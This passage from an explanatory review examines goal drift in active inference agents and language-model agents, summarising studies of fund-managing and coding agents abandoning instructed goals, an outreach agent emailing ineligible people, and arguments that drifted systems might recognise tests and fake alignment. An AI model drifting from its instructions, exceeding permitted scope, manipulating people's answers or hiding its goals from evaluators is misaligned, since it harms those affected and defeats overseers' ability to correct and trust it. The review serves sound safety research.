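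|---|---|---|
| Shin, Kim and Hwang | Its preferences | What the experts were trying to do |
| Paul and colleagues | How desirable each observation is as a step towards reward | The source of reward |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Which states to aim for next | The test of success and the reward |
| Friston and colleagues | How the world works | The rewards and punishments |
| Pepper | All its preferences | Only the counting rule and its settings |

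In all but the last, someone outside the agent has to provide a goal and get it right. In one task in the R-AIF study, a robot has to press a button behind a wall. If the success test relied on a camera and passed every episode in which the robot's arm hid the button, the agent would learn to prefer hiding it. More training would strengthen the mistake, because the agent has no other information about what success means.

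### Slow learning and the loss of control

Large starting counts and slow learning rates require a designer to choose the agent's initial preferences, but they don't require an outside goal. They only delay drift, so how large the counts need to be depends on how long the agent will run.

Suppose a machine makes one observation per second for a year, or about 31.5 million observations. It starts with a 90% preference for one outcome. To keep that preference above 89% even if every observation goes against it, the designer would need starting counts that total about 2.8 billion. Preference learning would then do almost nothing in that year, so the designer might as well switch it off.

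Sajid and colleagues tested Pepper in some runs where agents discarded old counts. In those runs, exploration rose slightly but steadily as the map changed more often, instead of peaking at an intermediate rate of change. They didn't test the opposite case, large starting counts, or compare learning rates.

Sajid and colleagues warn that a designer who gives up the reward function also gives up "the only clear communication channel" for controlling the agent, so they advise against using Pepper in autonomous vehicles without supervised training. A designer could also guide the agent by setting its starting counts to favour some outcomes, but the agent adds its later observations to the same counts. After enough driving in heavy traffic, a vehicle could come to prefer being stuck in a queue, whatever its starting counts. Supervised training has the same problem unless learning stops when the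 supervision does. The vehicle would then have fixed preferences, like most active inference agents, although it would have learned them.

### The case for goals that can change

Fixing an agent's preferences also preserves any mistakes the designer made in them. On the small frozen lake, the agent that had a preference against the hole but none for the Frisbee over plain ice never scored a point. More episodes would not have helped, because its preferences could not change with experience. Torresan and colleagues consider writing a preference distribution effectively the same as designing a reward function, and it is just as easy to get wrong.

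A goal can also be right at first but later go out of date. Paul and colleagues tested this by moving the goal to a random square every 10 episodes. They also used a larger maze and added 25% noise to the agents' moves and observations. Their long-range planner now did better than Dyna-Q, while Q-learning did worse than an agent that moved at random.

Paul and colleagues credit the planner's separate preference distribution, which it can replace when it finds the new goal. The Q-learning agent has no such distribution, and the old goal affects the values it has stored for squares all over the maze. The agents also planned in different ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the preferences. Still, it shows that changing a goal need not be slow or uncontrolled. Each time, the planner gave up its old goal completely because it had reached the new one, not because it had got used to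 being somewhere else.

Sajid and colleagues make a more ambitious case for revisable preferences. They argue that a designer often can't define the reward in advance in real environments. People and animals often act without an immediate reward signal, and their preferences adapt when circumstances change. An agent that learns its preferences could do the same in situations its designer didn't anticipate. The argument is strongest when nobody has a particular task in mind for the agent, because it then has no intended goal to drift from. But adapting to experience doesn't guarantee good preferences. Sajid and colleagues mention kleptomania as an example of the preferences and habits that people can acquire in this way.

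The remaining argument for revisable goals is that they can make an agent easier to correct. An agent that is certain its goal is right has no reason to listen when someone tells it otherwise. Uncertainty gives it a reason, provided that it is uncertain about something the other person knows.

### Asking people and counting cups

Suppose an agent brings someone a drink and doesn't know whether they want tea or coffee. It has a fixed log preference of +4 for a satisfied person and −4 for a dissatisfied one. What the person wants is a hidden state, like the location of the Frisbee. The agent thinks tea is 60% likely.

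If the agent brings tea immediately, its expected log preference is 0.8. If it asks first, and people's answers are right 95% of the time, this rises to 3.6. The agent will ask unless the penalty for asking exceeds 2.8 nats. If the person says "coffee", the agent's belief that they want coffee rises from 40% to 93%, and it brings coffee. If it had started out 99% sure that the person wanted tea, it would still have been 84% sure after the same answer, and would have brought tea.

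By contrast, suppose an agent learns its preferences by counting and has counts of 6 for tea and 4 for coffee. It also has a 60/40 split, but the split describes what the agent prefers to observe, and nothing the person knows could show that it is wrong. If the person says "coffee", the agent observes a spoken word, and the count for coffee stays at 4. To raise its preference for coffee to 93%, the agent would have to observe 72 cups of coffee. The effect would be the same whether someone served them to correct the agent or because the tea had run out.

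Both agents are open to change, but only the first can distinguish a correction from an accident. The first agent resolves its uncertainty through what people tell it, while the counting agent does so through whatever happens next. A designer who makes an agent's preferences uncertain, hoping it will accept correction, must therefore specify what the uncertainty is about. Low starting counts alone leave the agent easily influenced by anything that happens, including its designer's corrections.

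The first agent can also stop responding to corrections. Suppose it starts out undecided and hears "tea" twice. If it treats the answers as independent evidence about a wish that never changes, it becomes 99.7% sure that the person wants tea. When the person then says "coffee", the agent is still 95% sure about tea and ignores the new answer. If its model allows a 10% chance that the person has changed their mind since the last answer, the third answer makes coffee 68% likely, and the agent brings coffee. To keep an agent open to correction, the designer has to build in the possibility that people's wishes change.

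This approach depends on people being available, knowing what they want and answering honestly. It may also give the agent an incentive to influence the answers, as with any learning process it can rig. For example, an agent that can persuade everyone to want tea no longer needs to ask them what they want.

The agent's goals are not completely revisable either, because it always prefers a satisfied person. When it switches from tea to coffee, its belief about that person has changed, but C has not. The person can correct it about drinks by answering. But if satisfying them is the wrong goal, for instance because they keep asking for something that harms them, their answers won't change that goal, and somebody would have to rewrite C.

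## Do trained neural networks and language model agents drift in a similar way?

The similarity is only partial. Language models that act as agents sometimes abandon their instructed goal after a long run of behaviour that conflicts with it, much as a counting agent comes to prefer what it keeps observing. But most of the newer models tested keep their goals under ordinary pressure. When models do drift, how often they have encountered something is a poor predictor of which goals they end up pursuing.

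A counting agent drifts because it stores its preferences, updates them from its own observations, and uses the updated preferences to select what it observes next. Another system drifts by the same mechanism only if it does all three.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, but most models' weights stay fixed while people use them. The context changes during use. It is the text the model is working from, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. A model can therefore drift within one context while its weights stay fixed, or across rounds of training as its weights change. Drift within a context ends with that context, unless someone copies its text into another context or into training data.

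### Managing a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) tested goal drift within a context by having four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions, given in a system prompt at the start of the context, were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Every stock served one goal at the expense of the other.

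In the pressure test, the agent spent 30 simulated quarters receiving news and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it. In the switching test, the agent had instructions to pursue the other goal temporarily, as a step towards its main goal, and then to switch back. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

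They measured drift in two ways. Drift through actions is the share of the agent's budget that went into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. For drift through inaction, they took the share of the test run's final portfolio made up of stocks the agent should have sold, and subtracted the same share in the undisturbed run. For both scores, they counted negative differences as zero before averaging over 20 runs, so chance alone adds a little apparent drift. If the difference varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04.

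The effects in the pressure test were much larger. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift through actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every model.

The switching test was harder, even with the more forceful instruction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. Across models, drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through actions.

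### Continuing the record

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the agent and its instructions and adds more examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues first replaced the whole phase with one message that repeated a single token to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain much. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past responses with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these responses. They conclude that models tend to continue the patterns in their own history, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it are not statistically significant.

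The results with random strings are also weaker evidence about goals than the scores suggest. An agent that copies gibberish makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift, but it has picked up something closer to a habit than a rival goal. There is other evidence that goals change too. When the researchers asked the agents to state their goal after a switching test with added pressure, GPT-4o mini named one that departed from its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But the stated goal may itself be a continuation of the record.

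The same tendency can also keep a goal in place. In the pressure test, an agent that starts by following its instructions builds up a record of following them. In the switching test, however, an agent has to act against its record to do the right thing.

Newer models drift much less in the pressure test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running the last two with and without extended reasoning. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted in 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue for ten quarters. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning continued the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the instructed goal, and only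 GPT-5.1 did so when given a longer record from the switching test.

A language model that takes over this record is a little like an agent that starts with another agent's preference counts. Unlike that agent, which has only the counts to go on, the language model still has the original instructions in its context. Some models identified the correct goal but didn't fully pursue it, putting new money into the right stocks without selling the wrong ones.

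Menon and colleagues also tested how models' own history affects them. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude with extended reasoning usually switched too.

Rewriting the system prompt is the closest equivalent to rewriting an active inference agent's preferences (C). Behaviour that survives the change resembles a habit, like the rat's routine that continued after its reward lost its value. But the stocks on offer varied, so these agents could not repeat one action. They applied the old goal to new choices, which looks more like an unchanged preference.

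How easily models inherit drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, only Qwen3 showed notable drift after taking over a record produced under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than trading.

More recent models also differ widely. In *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose a harmful next action in none of 100 scenarios when given neutral instructions and a history of harmful actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76. Each scenario was a short, hand-written history with a single decision, and the models ran without extended reasoning where possible.

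### When a record doesn't lead to repetition

Showing a model its past choices doesn't always make it repeat them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to choose between two actions with set probabilities and made ten decisions in a row. They could see their earlier choices in one version but not in the other.

When the instructed probabilities were equal, five of the six models mostly alternated, switching actions between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. Independent coin tosses would switch 50% of the time. A Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the model of a simple preference-learning agent, would switch 33% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action. Coin tosses would produce that split in about 25% of sequences, and the urn in 9%.

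These models seem to have used the record to check how well they were following the instruction. Without it, Gemma 4 chose one of the actions 74% of the time instead of 50%. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched in 41% of decisions, which is closer to the urn. When the probabilities were unequal, the record left Nemotron and some other models choosing one action nearly all the time. The task shows that a record of past choices can push a model in either direction, but not what models do when they choose freely.

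*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that a conversation's history carries over into later responses most strongly for refusals and least for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like models with publicly available weights. The carryover disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. A Dirichlet count, by contrast, goes up by the same amount whether or not an observation fits with the ones before it.

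### Where drifting agents go

The counting rule also predicts the wrong direction of drift in an experiment with coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming tasks. A rule in the system prompt favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and comments in the code argued for the other value.

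When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violating the rule every time by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency, it largely kept to the rule. In other tests, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also drifted more readily towards security and privacy than away from them. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy.

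Saebo and colleagues infer that the agents drift towards values they already hold strongly from training. If a strongly held value corresponds to a high starting count, the counting rule predicts the reverse, because a high count is harder to raise by a given proportion. The result doesn't rule out counting, since a model already close to breaking a rule might need only a little pressure to break it. But the comments alone can't explain the direction of the drift, because they favoured different sides in different runs.

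Drift also depends on whether the agent has been told its goal. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong investment firm whose agent emailed performance updates to clients, while a manager sent six messages complaining that it was reaching too few people. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the system prompt specified who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people, although only 14 were eligible. The experiment relied mainly on one model, deepseek-chat.

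An agent with the vague prompt resembles an active inference agent with flat preferences, because neither has a specified goal to protect. It is debatable whether the language model agent drifted at all, since nobody had told it about the restrictions it broke. A coding agent that breaks a rule to protect passwords has drifted from its instructions, perhaps towards what its developers would want. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluators have no accepted criterion for goal drift, and distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

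### Training on text about AI

Training changes the weights, so it could change a model's goals more permanently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take on the behaviour that their training text attributes to AI systems. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

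They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The added documents described situations like those in the first column of results, but not like those in the second.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
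|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Models that read more about aligned AI made more aligned choices, as they would under the counting rule. But the rule doesn't easily explain why the documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect than those about misaligned AI, since the two sets were about the same size. If a model held one count for each kind of action and chose in proportion to the counts, each document about aligned AI would have to add about 33 times as much as one about misaligned AI.

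The good behaviour also carried over to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. Dirichlet counts don't generalise in this way, because observing one outcome doesn't increase the count for a similar one. In a neural network the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training on one can change others.

The order of training matters as well. Adding 500 million tokens of synthetic text in the last 1% of training changed the models' choices more than spreading about ten times as much throughout training. A counting agent that doesn't forget ends up with the same counts whatever order its observations come in. In this respect the networks are more like an agent that gives recent observations extra weight.

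Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also chose them less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. So the effects of training text can last through post-training, but their direction can change. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

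Training on behaviour alone can also change how a model describes itself. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained to choose withdrawal and inaction also began to write about exhaustion and worthlessness. This resembles Daryl Bem's proposal that people infer their attitudes from what they do. The paper suggests the simpler explanation that text about people who withdraw tends to contain such language, so producing it helps the model predict the behaviour.

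In both studies, the researchers chose what the models would learn from, so the observations were imposed and the models' own choices did not affect them.

### Is the loop closing?

The feedback would exist if a model's outputs influenced its later training. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models already fit active inference except that this feedback is missing. In their account, training corresponds to perception because it reduces the error in the model's predictions of text. Its outputs correspond to actions because people publish them, carry out the plans in them and change their minds after reading them. Some of the consequences end up in new text, but the model has no quick way to learn from them.

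They describe three ways to close this gap, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. A model's published outputs end up in the training data of the next model.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to train later versions of it.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

For the first two, Kulveit and colleagues also require successive models to be similar enough to count as one continuing agent. They predict that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves and lead them to change the world to match their own predictions. They argue this from the theory and don't test it.

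The first route could produce drift, but not if each new model favours a view exactly as often as its training text does. Suppose 60% of human writing on some question favours view A, and half of each new model's training text comes from people and half from the previous model. The share favouring A then stays at 60%.

Suppose each model exaggerates the majority view, producing A and B in proportion to the squares of their shares, as an agent with a precision of 2 would. The share of A then rises from one model to the next until it settles at 75%. If the previous model supplies 90% of the text, it settles at about 96%. The human text pulls the share back towards 60%, but the loop still amplifies the original preference. Without any human text, one view would eventually make up all of the text.

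This drift can happen without the model trying to influence its successor. Ordinary training on text rewards a model for predicting the documents it receives, not for having made them more predictable through its earlier outputs. A model trained this way is like Pepper, which changes its future preferences without planning to. Training that rewarded a model for the later effects of its outputs could create the incentive that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

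Unlike the simulated active inference agents, a language model has no separate preference table C. Its instructions, record and trained tendencies all act through the same next-token prediction, so a researcher can't read off its preferences or reset them by editing a table.

A language model's developers also decide what each round of training is for. They can remove the model's outputs from the data, reward different behaviour or stop training. They can also compare each version with what they intended, at least for behaviour they can observe, whereas nobody checks a counting agent's preferences between episodes.

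### Would drift lead to hidden misalignment?

If misalignment were always visible, developers could find and correct it. People concerned with AI safety disagree about whether a system that starts out aligned would drift into misalignment, and whether it would hide the change.

According to the argument for drift, developers keep training aligned systems, often to improve their abilities, and each round of training might change a system's goals slightly. Most possible goals conflict with what the developers want, so after enough changes the system would probably have a goal they didn't intend.

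The reply is that random change does not favour *hidden* misalignment. To hide a bad goal, a system has to recognise when people are testing it and behave well at those times. A random change is far more likely to cause faults that show up in tests as well as in ordinary use. If a change made a system misbehave in a random 30% of situations, the system would pass all 20 of 20 independent tests only about 0.08% of the time.

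This reply is strong against purely random drift, but testing is also a form of selection. Suppose one in 1,000 systems that drift into misalignment behaves well whenever someone tests it, and the other 999 have random faults. On average, fewer than one of the 999 would pass all 20 tests. The system that hides its goal would certainly pass, so it would make up more than half of the misaligned systems that got through. So hidden misalignment can be common among the drifted systems that developers release, even if it is rare among all systems that drift. If developers trained a system on the same tests until it passed, they might also reward it for recognising the tests.

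A system could also protect a goal deliberately. Tice and colleagues discuss how a model might acquire an unintended goal early in post-training, recognise that it is in training, and pretend to be aligned so that the goal survives. The model would need foresight, which the counting agents lack, and loyalty to its present goals. They suggest that a model that enters post-training with values close to the intended ones might be less likely to behave this way, but their experiments don't test this. They also note that researchers know little about how goals form in language models.

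They did observe a smaller, visible change. The model trained on text about aligned AI became slightly more misaligned after post-training, which they attribute to safety data that focused on misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI systems. This is evidence that later training can unintentionally weaken an earlier tendency, but not that the model had begun to hide its goals.

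The drift in the agent experiments was also visible in what the agents told users and in their logs. Grok Code Fast 1 told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent with clear instructions emailed ineligible people in only 4 of 15 runs, but its search logs showed that it had looked beyond the permitted group in all 15.
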